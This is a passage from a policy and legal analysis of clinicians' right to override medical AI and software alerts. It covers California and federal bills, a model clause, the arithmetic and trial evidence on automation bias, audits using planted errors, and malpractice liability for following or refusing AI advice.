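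Another law Newsom signed that day, SB 947, forbids employers from July 2027 to discipline or fire a worker on the basis of software output alone. If a hospital's software ranked nurses by how often they overrode alerts, a manager would need other evidence before firing the nurse with the most overrides. But a manager who disliked a particular override could still discipline the nurse without using any software.

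Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for. The two they lost were about health care workers. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, welcomed the new laws but said there was still work to do on AI in health care and human oversight.

### The federal Right to Override Act

Senator Markey's *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997, 2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, combines a right to override with protection from retaliation. It covers anyone who employs health professionals or gives them admitting privileges, including insurers. Its definition of software includes algorithms based on clinical guidelines as well as models trained on data, so it would cover many of the older alerts that AB 1979 does not.

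The bill defines an override as "making a decision contrary to" the software's output. Employers would need a policy that lets a professional do this "in a timely manner" if she judges it appropriate for the patient or if the law requires it. The bill does not define "timely". It should mean minutes for a sepsis alert that calls for fluids, but a few hours might be soon enough for a decision about next week's treatment. The definition also covers only making the decision, so it might not help a doctor whose order is blocked by a hard stop. A drafter should add that the decision must take effect.

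S. 2997 bars employers from sharing data that shows how often an identifiable professional follows or overrides AI. It makes exceptions for telling patients about decisions in their care and for legal cases involving malpractice, negligence or other violations. The ban would make it harder for managers to rank nurses by how often they follow the AI. It could also make it harder to notice a doctor who wrongly dismisses every kidney alert, or one who approves 400 recommendations a day without reading them. The bill lets employers review how well the software performs, but it isn't clear whether a hospital's own peer reviewers could see one doctor's overrides. An explicit exception for confidential peer review would make clear that they can.

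Each employer would have to set up a committee on its AI, with at least as many non-managers as managers, and union members where there is a union. The committee would meet at least every three months and advise on policy. The employer would have to review the committee's suggestions, but the committee could not switch off a bad alert.

The ban on retaliation covers dismissal, worse schedules, poor evaluations and lost promotions. The Labor Department could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, or $769,870 for repeat violations. Workers could also sue, and a court could award $5,000 to $20,000 for each act of retaliation for an override, on top of other damages. The range is $10,000 to $100,000 for retaliation against someone who complained or exercised a right under the act.

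The bill uses "because" where AB 2575 used "solely". For complaints to the Labor Department, it borrows the burden of proof from a law protecting aviation whistleblowers. Under that law, a worker must show that her protected act contributed to the punishment, and the employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. The nurse who was late twice would have a much better chance under this test.

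The hospitals' complaint about unreviewed overrides applies more strongly to S. 2997 than to AB 2575, because S. 2997 protects an override if the professional herself judges it appropriate. The main check is malpractice law, since the bill doesn't protect her from a patient's lawsuit. A hospital that saw a nurse repeatedly dismiss correct alerts might have to wait for a patient to be harmed before it could safely discipline her.

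Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill on 9 October 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health committee. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### Banning a whole function

A legislature can avoid arguments about independent judgment by banning AI from a function altogether. Several states have done this for psychotherapy, in different ways.

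In Illinois, only a qualified professional may provide therapy, according to National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy*. A therapist there may use AI to draft recommendations and treatment plans if she reviews and approves them, but not to "detect emotions or mental states", even if she checks the result. Nevada generally limits therapists to using AI for administrative tasks, while Utah permits mental-health chatbots that disclose they are AI.

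A ban of this kind is easier to enforce than AB 1979. An inspector in Illinois who finds a therapist using emotion-detection software doesn't need to know how long she spent reviewing its output. But the ban would still apply if someone built software that reliably detected when a patient was becoming suicidal. A supporter of the rights-based approach might accept that, believing that a patient in distress is owed a person's attention. Someone who prefers the risk-based approach would want the ban to end once there was good evidence that the software worked.

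California's SB 903 would have allowed AI to make therapeutic decisions only with a licensed professional's review and approval. It also covered diagnosis, treatment plans and triage, and it would have banned companies from marketing chatbots as therapists. The National Union of Healthcare Workers, which filed the complaint about Kaiser's mental-health screening, backed the bill.

TechNet, which represents technology companies, said California's AI therapy bill would put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of tools that help patients reach care faster, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice* (2026). Nearly a third of Californians do live in areas with too few mental health providers, according to a press release from the bill's author, *California State Senate Approves Legislation to Protect Against Dangerous AI Therapy Products* (EIN Presswire).

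The bottleneck might be small, however. At the pace the union described for Kaiser's old phone screening, a therapist would need 10 to 15 hours to screen 60 patients. If the therapist could instead approve an algorithm's recommendation in two minutes, 60 patients would take two hours. It is harder to say whether a two-minute approval, made without speaking to the patient, would protect anyone.

Newsom vetoed SB 903 as too broad. In his veto message, quoted by National Law Review, he objected to "requiring routine screening determinations to receive direct approval". Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, plans to reintroduce it. In the meantime, AB 1979 will stop clinics from using AI as a therapist, but the ban doesn't cover companies that sell chatbots directly to the public. The new law requires such a company to keep users' medical information confidential only if it markets its chatbot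 for health.

The two vetoes left California without a rule on how closely routine triage must be checked. A narrower bill could let software sort patients with mild symptoms and require a clinician to review, within a fixed number of hours, anyone who reports thoughts of self-harm.

### Federal efforts to limit state laws

President Trump's Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, calls for "a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI" and opposes "cumbersome regulation". An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law such as AB 1979. Displacing that law would require Congress to pass a statute, an agency to adopt a rule within the powers Congress has given it, or a court to find a conflict with existing federal law.

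Congress had not passed comprehensive AI legislation by the end of September 2026, when Newsom criticized it for failing to do so, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. The White House accord that technology companies signed that week is voluntary, and Medicare's roadmap for a single national standard on clinical AI is also nonbinding. In Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, the law firm WilmerHale says the federal government favors industry self-regulation.

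State rules therefore still apply to hospitals, but their future is uncertain. Drafters can lower the risk by regulating hospitals and clinics, as AB 1979 does. This mostly avoids the federal laws that override state rules on Medicare Advantage and employers' health plans. Federal law also bars some state requirements for medical devices, so a rule on how a hospital uses software is safer than one on how a manufacturer designs it. S. 2997 would leave state laws and union contracts in force.

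### A model clause

The following clause draws on these laws and on the evidence from bedside alerts and end-of-life care. Nobody has tested it. A legislature could enact it, or a hospital could adopt its first four paragraphs as policy.

1. A hospital, clinic or medical practice that uses software to recommend, block or time a patient's care must give the clinician responsible for that care the information, time and authority to decide otherwise, and must let her decision take effect.
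2. It may require a colleague's permission first only if a colleague can answer before the delay harms the patient.
3. No software output may start the withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment, either by itself or through a policy that makes it binding.
4. An employer may not penalize a clinician because she departed from an output or followed one, unless reviewers from her own profession find that her care fell below the accepted standard.
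5. The health department enforces paragraphs 1 to 3 and may inspect records of review times and disagreements. The labor agency enforces paragraph 4.
6. Nothing in this clause permits treatment that the patient, or the person lawfully deciding for her, has refused.

| Phrase | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| "hospital, clinic or medical practice" | These organizations write the protocols. Insurers need a separate rule, because this one would make them pay for whatever a doctor ordered. |
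| "software" | It covers fixed-rule alerts as well as AI, so a nurse does not have to know how an alert works. |
| "recommend, block or time" | A block or a place in a queue can change care as much as a recommendation can. |
| "the clinician responsible for that care" | A committee's freedom to disagree does not satisfy the duty. |
| "information, time and authority" | A reject button is not enough for a doctor with 72 seconds per patient. There is no fixed minimum, because a renewal takes less time than an emergency. |
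| "let her decision take effect" | A doctor can disagree with a hard stop and still be unable to get the drug to her patient. |
| "before the delay harms the patient" | It allows a pump's dose limit that a nearby colleague can release, but not a rule that sends a nurse to look for a supervisor while her patient gets worse. |
| "through a policy that makes it binding" | Without these words, a hospital could follow the 5% threshold and say that its policy, not the software, ended treatment. |
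| "because" | "Solely" would let an employer escape by adding a second complaint. |
| "or followed one" | Protecting only refusals would encourage clinicians to refuse good advice. |
| "reviewers from her own profession" | Hospitals can still correct dangerous overrides, and the labor agency does not have to judge medical care. |
| "records of review times and disagreements" | An inspector can compare the workload with what reviewers actually did. |
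| "has refused" | A clinician's right to override software gives her no power over a patient who does not want the treatment. |

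## Testing whether clinicians' overrides help patients

A law can let clinicians refuse a machine's advice, but patients benefit only if refusing bad advice helps them more than refusing good advice harms them. A hospital can measure this, and the arithmetic is simple for a yes-or-no decision.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a model says whether each patient on a ward has sepsis, and a clinician accepts or reverses each answer. Three numbers determine how often the final answer is right:

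- a is the share of the model's outputs that are right;
- h is the share of its wrong outputs that the clinician reverses;
- f is the share of its right outputs that she reverses.

Final accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

The first term covers the model's correct outputs that the clinician leaves alone, and the second covers the wrong ones she corrects. The table applies the formula to 10,000 patients, assuming she catches 60% of the model's errors.

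| Model's accuracy (a) | Right outputs reversed (f) | Errors she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 600 | 450 | 91.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 600 | 900 | 87.0% |
| 99% | 5% | 60 | 495 | 94.7% |

A clinician's overrides raise accuracy only if f/h is below (1 − a)/a, where a is the share of the model's outputs that are right, h is the share of wrong outputs she overrides, and f is the share of right outputs she overrides. When the model is right 90% of the time, the limit is 1/9, so a clinician who catches 60% of errors must reverse less than about 6.7% of the right outputs to improve accuracy. When the model is right 99% of the time, the limit is 1/99, and she must reverse less than about 0.6% of them. The clinician in the last row judges outputs as well as the one in the first, but her overrides make the results worse.

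Put more simply, more than half of her reversals must be right. In the first row, 600 of 1,050 are right (57%), and in the second, 600 of 1,500 (40%). A hospital can test this by checking a sample of reversals, without knowing the model's overall accuracy. If a question has more than two possible answers, a clinician can replace one wrong answer with another, so the hospital has to compare the number of errors she corrected with the number of right answers she changed to wrong ones.

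The formula counts all errors as equally bad, but they rarely are. Suppose software recommends stopping life support for 100 patients and is wrong about 10 of them, who would recover if it continued. Doctors continue life support for 6 of those 10 and for 18 of the other 90. Accuracy falls from 90% to 78%, but the overrides save six people and keep 18 dying patients on a ventilator longer. Anyone who thinks saving one life justifies prolonging three deaths should want these overrides. A hospital should therefore calculate h and f separately for advice to stop treatment and advice to continue it.

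### Planting errors

A good model makes mistakes too rarely for researchers to measure h quickly by waiting for errors to occur, so they plant some. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. The advice was error-free for half of the doctors and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other half.

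The doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice included planted errors, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment. They put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the second group put the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with errors. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

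The trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from missing out on useful help rather than from being misled. It also had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped, only that it did not prevent the problem.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial of a remedy. In it, 72 AI-trained doctors worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice was again deliberately wrong in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a traffic light that rated its advice on each case. Three other language models supplied the ratings. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

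AI models also set the traffic light. If they share the mistakes in the advice they rate, a green light could make a doctor less likely to catch those mistakes. A hospital that adopted the traffic light would need to retest its doctors with errors that the light doesn't flag.

Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was right, both the least and the most experienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 19.8% correctly and the most experienced 45.5%.

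### Clinicians with AI against AI alone

An AI can improve a doctor's work and still do better on its own. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises an early sign of this, a 2024 trial of 50 doctors. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76% on written cases, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

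Later trials found larger benefits for doctors. In Everett and colleagues' *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians using an AI customised for collaboration scored 9.9 points higher than with conventional resources when the AI gave its opinion first, and 6.8 points higher when they gave theirs first. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. Asking doctors to write down their own view first, as the procedure for end-of-life disagreements does, might therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, though the trial cannot rule out a meaningful reduction. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that, in either order, clinicians working with the AI had not been shown to do better than the AI alone.

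*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) drew on 100 real cases in which general doctors had written to a specialist for advice. The researchers asked 101 American generalists to write management plans for six cases each: two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 available, and two with any tool they liked. Specialists had already rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm, and the researchers scored the plans against those ratings.

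Access to AI improved the doctors' plans, but they still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. Doctors often left out valuable steps that the AI had suggested. If they had included those steps, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the AI's. The doctors therefore had something to add, but they lost more by ignoring good advice than they gained from their own additions. When they used the AI, they exchanged fewer than two messages with it on average.

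The AI systems were far from safe. Following their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are hard for a reviewer to notice because there is nothing on the screen to disagree with.

Few papers report their experiments in enough detail to calculate h and f, though *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) does. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer and its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply the following results for the 736 answers.

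| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| AI wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

The AI alone was right 87.5% of the time. The doctors reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong, so h was 34%. They gave a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right, so f was 10%. The ratio f/h was about 0.31, more than twice the limit of 0.14 for a model that accurate. The doctors gave 87 more right answers with the AI than they had alone, but they would have given 123 more than alone if they had accepted all its answers.

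That result depends on how good the AI was at these questions. On open-ended questions based on case reports published after its training, a version built on the same family of models was right only 62.2% of the time. At that accuracy the limit is 0.61, and doctors with the same h and f would improve on the AI. Doctors would not behave exactly the same way on the new questions, and accuracy on the two kinds of question is not directly comparable. Still, a hospital cannot assume that overrides that do harm on familiar cases also do harm on new ones.

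Chanda and colleagues also asked the doctors whether the cited sources supported the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, doctors who had been right and saw no support for its answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a source supported the wrong answer kept their own in only 8 of 23. US law exempts some software from device regulation partly because clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. In this study, reviewing the basis helped doctors when the sources looked weak but misled them when the sources looked strong. But the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been harder to reject for other reasons.

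*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a study of ear images, points the same way. Clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. When they accepted the AI's answer, in 395 cases, their final diagnosis was right 95.9% of the time. When they rejected it, in the other 104, they were right in only 33 (31.7%). Professors were right in 11 of their 26 rejections and junior residents in 8 of 48. These overrides lowered accuracy if the AI was right in more than 33 of the 104 cases. That seems likely, but the clinicians' errors alone don't prove it, because the AI could have been wrong in the same cases.

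Much of this evidence comes from experiments in which the doctors and the AI worked from the same text or images. At the bedside, a doctor can see that her patient is struggling to breathe or learn that he stopped taking his tablets, and the software may have neither fact. The experiments therefore probably underestimate how useful overrides are in practice. They are more relevant to radiology, where the image contains most of the evidence, than to the care of the woman with pneumonia, whose doctor has noticed small signs of improvement.

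### Losing the skill to disagree

A clinician can catch a machine's errors only if she can still do the task herself. In *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*, a short article in The Lancet, Tyler Berzin described growing concern that clinicians who hand tasks and reasoning to AI will lose skills (excerpted by the global health network HIFA, 2025).

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out adenomas. They compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma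 in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after.

If exposure to AI caused the whole difference, then in about 6 of every 100 patients, doctors working without it missed adenomas they would previously have found. But the study was observational, so the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. All of the doctors were experienced, so the study provides no evidence about trainees, who may never acquire the skill. It also cannot show whether the loss would last.

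Even a modest loss of skill could cancel the benefit of overrides. In the first row of the earlier table, the clinician caught 60% of the model's errors and raised accuracy from 90% to 91.5%. If she later caught only 45%, with nothing else changed, accuracy would fall back to 90%, the same as the model's alone. A hospital that tests its staff in the year it buys the software therefore needs to test them again later.

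Hospitals could also require regular practice. Gerdes, in *Human-Centered AI in Healthcare*, cites European guidelines that require breast radiologists to read at least 1,000 mammograms a year to keep their skills, and at least 5,000 if they work in screening. She warns that AI that filters out the simple cases could leave radiologists with too little exposure to normal variation. A hospital could set aside some scans for radiologists to read before they see the AI's result. This would let radiologists practise working without the AI while patients still benefit from it.

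### "Symbolic reassurance"

In *Who's really in the loop?* (The Lancet, June 2026), Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that human review of medical AI works "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". They give three reasons. AI can spread existing inequities on a scale that no individual reviewer can correct. A single reviewer, whom the rules treat as neutral, will miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning AI outputs properly.

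They propose treating AI as one voice in a clinical discussion, letting communities suspend harmful systems, and moving responsibility from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy AI. They also argue that rules that assume someone is always available to check are unrealistic in poorer countries, where clinicians have enormous patient loads, and may add to the risk. Pakenham-Walsh (2026), who coordinates HIFA, called their case compelling.

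The experiments support the third reason best, but they do not show that review is only symbolic. The dermatologists corrected a third of the AI's errors, which is some protection, though they introduced more errors than they corrected. The first two reasons rest more on social theory, and hospitals could test them by measuring h separately for different groups of patients.

No direct reply to the article appears to have been published, but other writers disagree about what to do about the same problem. A few weeks earlier in the BMJ, Toro-Tobon and colleagues argued in *Clinician in the loop* (2026) that clinician review shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and cannot serve as a failsafe. In their example, a doctor thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst, but an AI classifies it as highly suspicious. Accepting the output could lead to a needless biopsy, while overriding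 it requires extra documentation and risks delaying a cancer diagnosis.

Law professor W. Nicholson Price II would reduce the clinician's role in oversight, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cites studies in which AI alone outperformed people with access to the same AI, but acknowledges that they do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

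Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who would instead fix human review. They agree that a clinician's involvement is not enough, but they think her judgment can protect patients if she knows the system and has the time to assess its outputs, the authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. On this view, whether she should keep the task depends on whether her hospital can meet those conditions, which an audit can establish.

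### First, check time, information and authority

An audit should check these conditions first, because the later results mean little if they aren't met. If a nurse needs twenty minutes and a supervisor's permission to override an alert, a low override rate reflects the difficulty of overriding rather than her judgment. *Beyond Automation* adds independence as a condition. A doctor may have time and information but still not feel free to ignore a threshold set by their manager.

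An auditor could test these conditions by creating a test patient on a night shift, having the nurse on duty override the software, and recording how many screens and phone calls she needed and how long it took for the treatment to change. The auditor should also measure how much time reviewers have for each output on a busy day and check whether they can see the facts behind that output. For the life-support software, the auditor should check whether the doctor on duty at 3 a.m. can keep the patient on the ventilator without waiting for a committee.

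### Then insert known errors

The hospital next gives clinicians a mix of outputs it knows to be right and outputs it knows to be wrong. It should use old cases or a copy of the system, so that no planted error can reach a patient. Staff should know that tests take place but not when. In the trials described above, half of the cases contained planted errors, which may have made doctors more suspicious or more easily confused than they would be at work. A hospital whose software is wrong 10% of the time should plant errors in about 10% of the test cases.

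Small tests give imprecise estimates. If clinicians catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the true share could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. Measuring f, the share of right outputs that clinicians wrongly reverse, takes even more cases. If they reverse 5 of 100, the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%, a range that includes both the helpful 5% and the harmful 10% in the first table. If they reverse 50 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 4% to 7%. No single clinician can do that many tests, so the hospital has to combine results from many people, and the average may then hide a clinician who accepts every output.

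### Log overrides and reasons

Hospitals can use planted errors to test what clinicians are able to do, and logs to see what they do with real patients. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists what a hospital can learn from people who review AI outputs: their edits, overrides, acceptances and ratings, what they did next, and how much work it took.

If the log starts when the AI's output appears, it can't show when a doctor saw the 4% score and changed her mind. The procedure for end-of-life disagreements avoids this problem by having the doctor write down her view before she sees the output. For routine decisions, the hospital could do the same in a random sample of cases, since asking every time would take too long.

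The menu of reasons should separate refusals based on what the clinician knows from those based on what she lacks, such as time. "The patient told me something that is not in the record" points to missing data, "I disagree with the assessment" points to a possible fault in the model, and "I have no time now" points to a staffing problem. Singh and colleagues warn that software that learned from refusals without separating these reasons could stop making good recommendations.

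### Compare outcomes

To know whether an override helped, the hospital has to find out if the clinician or the software was right. For a sepsis alert, laboratory results and a later chart review can often settle this, as long as the reviewers do not know the software's output.

Simply comparing patients whose clinicians overrode the software with those whose clinicians followed it would be misleading. Clinicians tend to override the software when a patient is unusual, and unusual patients may do worse whatever anyone decides. A fairer method is silent deployment, in which the software runs but nobody treating the patient sees its output. The hospital can then compare the software's answers with the clinicians' unaided ones. If the hospital later shows the output on randomly chosen wards, it can also see how clinicians do with the software's help.

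The hospital also has to decide what counts as success. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. People can take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or rely on it so well that together they do better than either alone. Overrides might achieve the first without the third. For example, a doctor who usually adds nothing to a sepsis model may be indispensable when its data feed breaks.

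Outcomes are least helpful for judging decisions to stop life support, because of the self-fulfilling prophecy. For these decisions, the audit has to rely mostly on its first two steps and on independent opinions from specialists.

### Look at very low and very high override rates

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but also the easiest to misread. Suppose clinicians at two hospitals override 1% of outputs, and every override corrects an error. At the first hospital, the model is right 99% of the time, so the overrides raise accuracy to 100%. At the second, the model is right 90% of the time, so clinicians catch only one error in ten. Accuracy rises to 91%, leaving 90 errors in every 1,000 outputs.

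| Override rate | What it may mean | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | The model is very accurate | Outcomes confirm it, and clinicians catch planted errors |
| Near zero | Clinicians accept outputs without judging them | They miss planted errors, or approve outputs faster than anyone could read them |
| Near zero | Overriding is too hard or too risky | They notice planted errors but let them stand |
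| Very high | The model is poor, or tells clinicians what they already know | Reviewers find most of the overrides right |
| Very high | Clinicians dismiss outputs by habit or lack time | They also dismiss planted outputs that are right and important |
| Very high | Clinicians lack the skill or resources to follow good advice | The reasons they give, and what happens after training |

A very high override rate can be a reason to change the software before blaming the staff. Clinicians often dismiss nearly all medication alerts, for example, and are mostly right to do so. A very high or very low rate proves nothing by itself, but the hospital should look more closely at either one. It should also look into a sudden change, which may follow a software update, a new protocol or a warning from a manager.

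### Learning from the logs or punishing with them

A hospital can use a log of overrides to improve its software, but a manager can also use it to discipline a nurse. Singh and colleagues propose a system that would link these uses closely. It would learn from overrides which recommendations are good, and also estimate which clinicians can reliably judge which recommendations. It would need those estimates to interpret the overrides, because a refusal by an expert means something different from a refusal by a beginner. A hospital that built the system would therefore also have a score for every clinician. Singh and colleagues have not yet published a test of the system's predictions.

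If staff expect to be punished for overrides, they will change what they record. A nurse who thinks an alert is wrong may follow it to keep her override rate low, or override it and choose the reason on the menu that sounds safest. The log would show high agreement and sensible reasons, and the hospital would lose the evidence it needs to find the software's errors.

Judging clinicians by their override rates can also be unfair. Suppose a sepsis alert is right about 80% of patients on most wards but only 40% on the leukemia ward, where it mistakes the effects of leukemia for sepsis. A nurse who judged every alert correctly would override 60% of them on the leukemia ward but only 20% on most other wards. A manager who ranked nurses by override rate would put the leukemia nurse at the bottom, below equally good nurses elsewhere.

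S. 2997's limits on sharing data about identifiable clinicians have a drawback, because a hospital that never looks at individuals may miss a careless one.

One solution is to separate the two uses. The team that maintains the software would get the reasons and outcomes without clinicians' names, though on a small ward it might need to combine several months of data so that nobody could guess who was on duty. Confidential peer reviewers could see names only after a patient came to harm or a clinician repeatedly failed tests with planted errors. They would judge the care from the patients' records, without treating the number of overrides as misconduct. Managers would see only ward totals.

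The tests should count both kinds of failure, so that a doctor who accepts every planted error gets the same attention as one who rejects every correct output. Either doctor should usually get training or a lighter workload first, because many competent doctors made the same mistakes in the experiments.

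## Who answers when following or refusing the machine causes harm

A doctor who disagrees with software has to consider her own legal risk as well as the patient's interests. If the patient comes to harm, the patient may sue her whether she followed the output or refused it. If she refused it, the patient can also show a jury that the software had the right answer.

Courts in the United States and Germany apply broadly the same test for malpractice, which Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) summarise in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. The patient generally has to prove that the clinician owed her a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused her injury. A clinician breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful clinician would have done in the same circumstances. In the United States,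 a jury usually decides whether the clinician met that standard after hearing experts hired by each side. German courts appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often settles the matter.

### The four cases

| What the clinician does | Usual result for the patient | How negligence law treats the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | She benefits | No liability, even if she dies of her illness anyway, unless the clinician carries out the treatment badly |
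| Follows wrong advice | Harm | Liable if a careful colleague would have noticed the error; usually not if the advice matched standard care |
| Refuses right advice | Harm | Liable if she withheld standard care without good reason; usually not if the advice was unusual and she gave standard care |
| Refuses wrong advice | Harm avoided | No liability, because there is no injury |

A doctor's liability depends more on the standard of care than on the software's accuracy. Suppose a program recommends five times the usual dose of a drug for certain patients and is right 90% of the time. A doctor who gives one of them the usual dose has probably done what most careful colleagues would do, so she has a good defence even though the higher dose was more likely to be right. If another program recommends the usual dose and is right only 60% of the time, a doctor who follows it has a good defence when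 it is wrong.

Accuracy still counts as evidence. Once good trials show that the first program works and most hospitals follow it, a careful doctor would probably follow it too, and the high dose would become standard care. Until then, the law seems to favour doctors who ignore good but unusual advice. Some legal scholars feared that this would keep useful AI out of medicine.

### What mock jurors think

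In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested that fear on a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults in March 2020. They excluded about a third, mostly for failing comprehension checks, which left 1,356. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital's AI recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or 4,500 mg. Her doctor accepts the advice or gives the other dose, and in every version the treatment harms her. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

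In the experiment, the patient is always harmed, so the doctor has either accepted wrong advice or rejected correct advice. These are the two cases most likely to reach a court. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians.

| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
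|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| High dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| High dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, US adults rated the same dose 1.22 points lower when the doctor gave it against the AI's advice, but rated the high dose only 0.68 points lower than the standard one. By 2023 these gaps had shrunk to 0.42 and 0.29 points. The surveys differed in wording and recruitment, so the drop may not reflect a change in public opinion, but the newer figures suggest a much smaller penalty for refusing the AI's advice.

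In the newer study, all three groups judged accepting and rejecting unusual AI advice about equally reasonable. A doctor who rejects such advice and gives standard care may therefore get less protection from a jury than the law traditionally offers. The German physicians rated the high dose as highly as the standard one when the AI had recommended it. Their ratings matter because German courts rely on experts from the same profession.

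These ratings are not verdicts, and the participants heard no expert witnesses. Both studies also used the same cancer scenario. Nearly all the averages are above the midpoint of 4, so many participants found even the lower-rated decisions reasonable. Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, although lawyers negotiate with a jury's likely view in mind.

### Radiologists who miss what the software found

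In other experiments, participants judged a doctor who missed something that AI had pointed out. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 participants judged two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a version without AI or to one of four versions that gave different information about the AI. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, said that missing something the AI had caught could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. When the AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% of participants found against the radiologist, according to AZmed, which sells radiology software.

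Penn State reported that participants were less likely to blame the radiologist if the AI had also missed the abnormality. They were also more lenient when they knew how often the AI was wrong.

Error rates should matter to a jury. Suppose software flags 100 scans for bleeding, and 40 of them show no bleed. A radiologist correctly rejects those 40 flags but also rejects 2 of the 60 real ones. She was right in 40 of her 42 refusals, but only the other two can lead to a lawsuit over a missed bleed. Each jury therefore sees a case in which the software was right and she was wrong. Unless someone tells the jurors about the 40 false alarms, they may think only a careless doctor would reject a flag.

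How a radiologist works can also affect the verdict. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a later experiment in which mock jurors considered a case where a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI flagged. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse and caused irreversible injury. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of the jurors thought the radiologist was at fault if she had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% if she had looked twice.

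The missed bleed and the injury were the same in both versions, so jurors were responding to how careful she seemed. But if a second look took three minutes, a radiologist with 60 scans a day would need three more hours. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that each practice has to weigh that time against the lower risk of liability.

### How liability affects the decision to refuse

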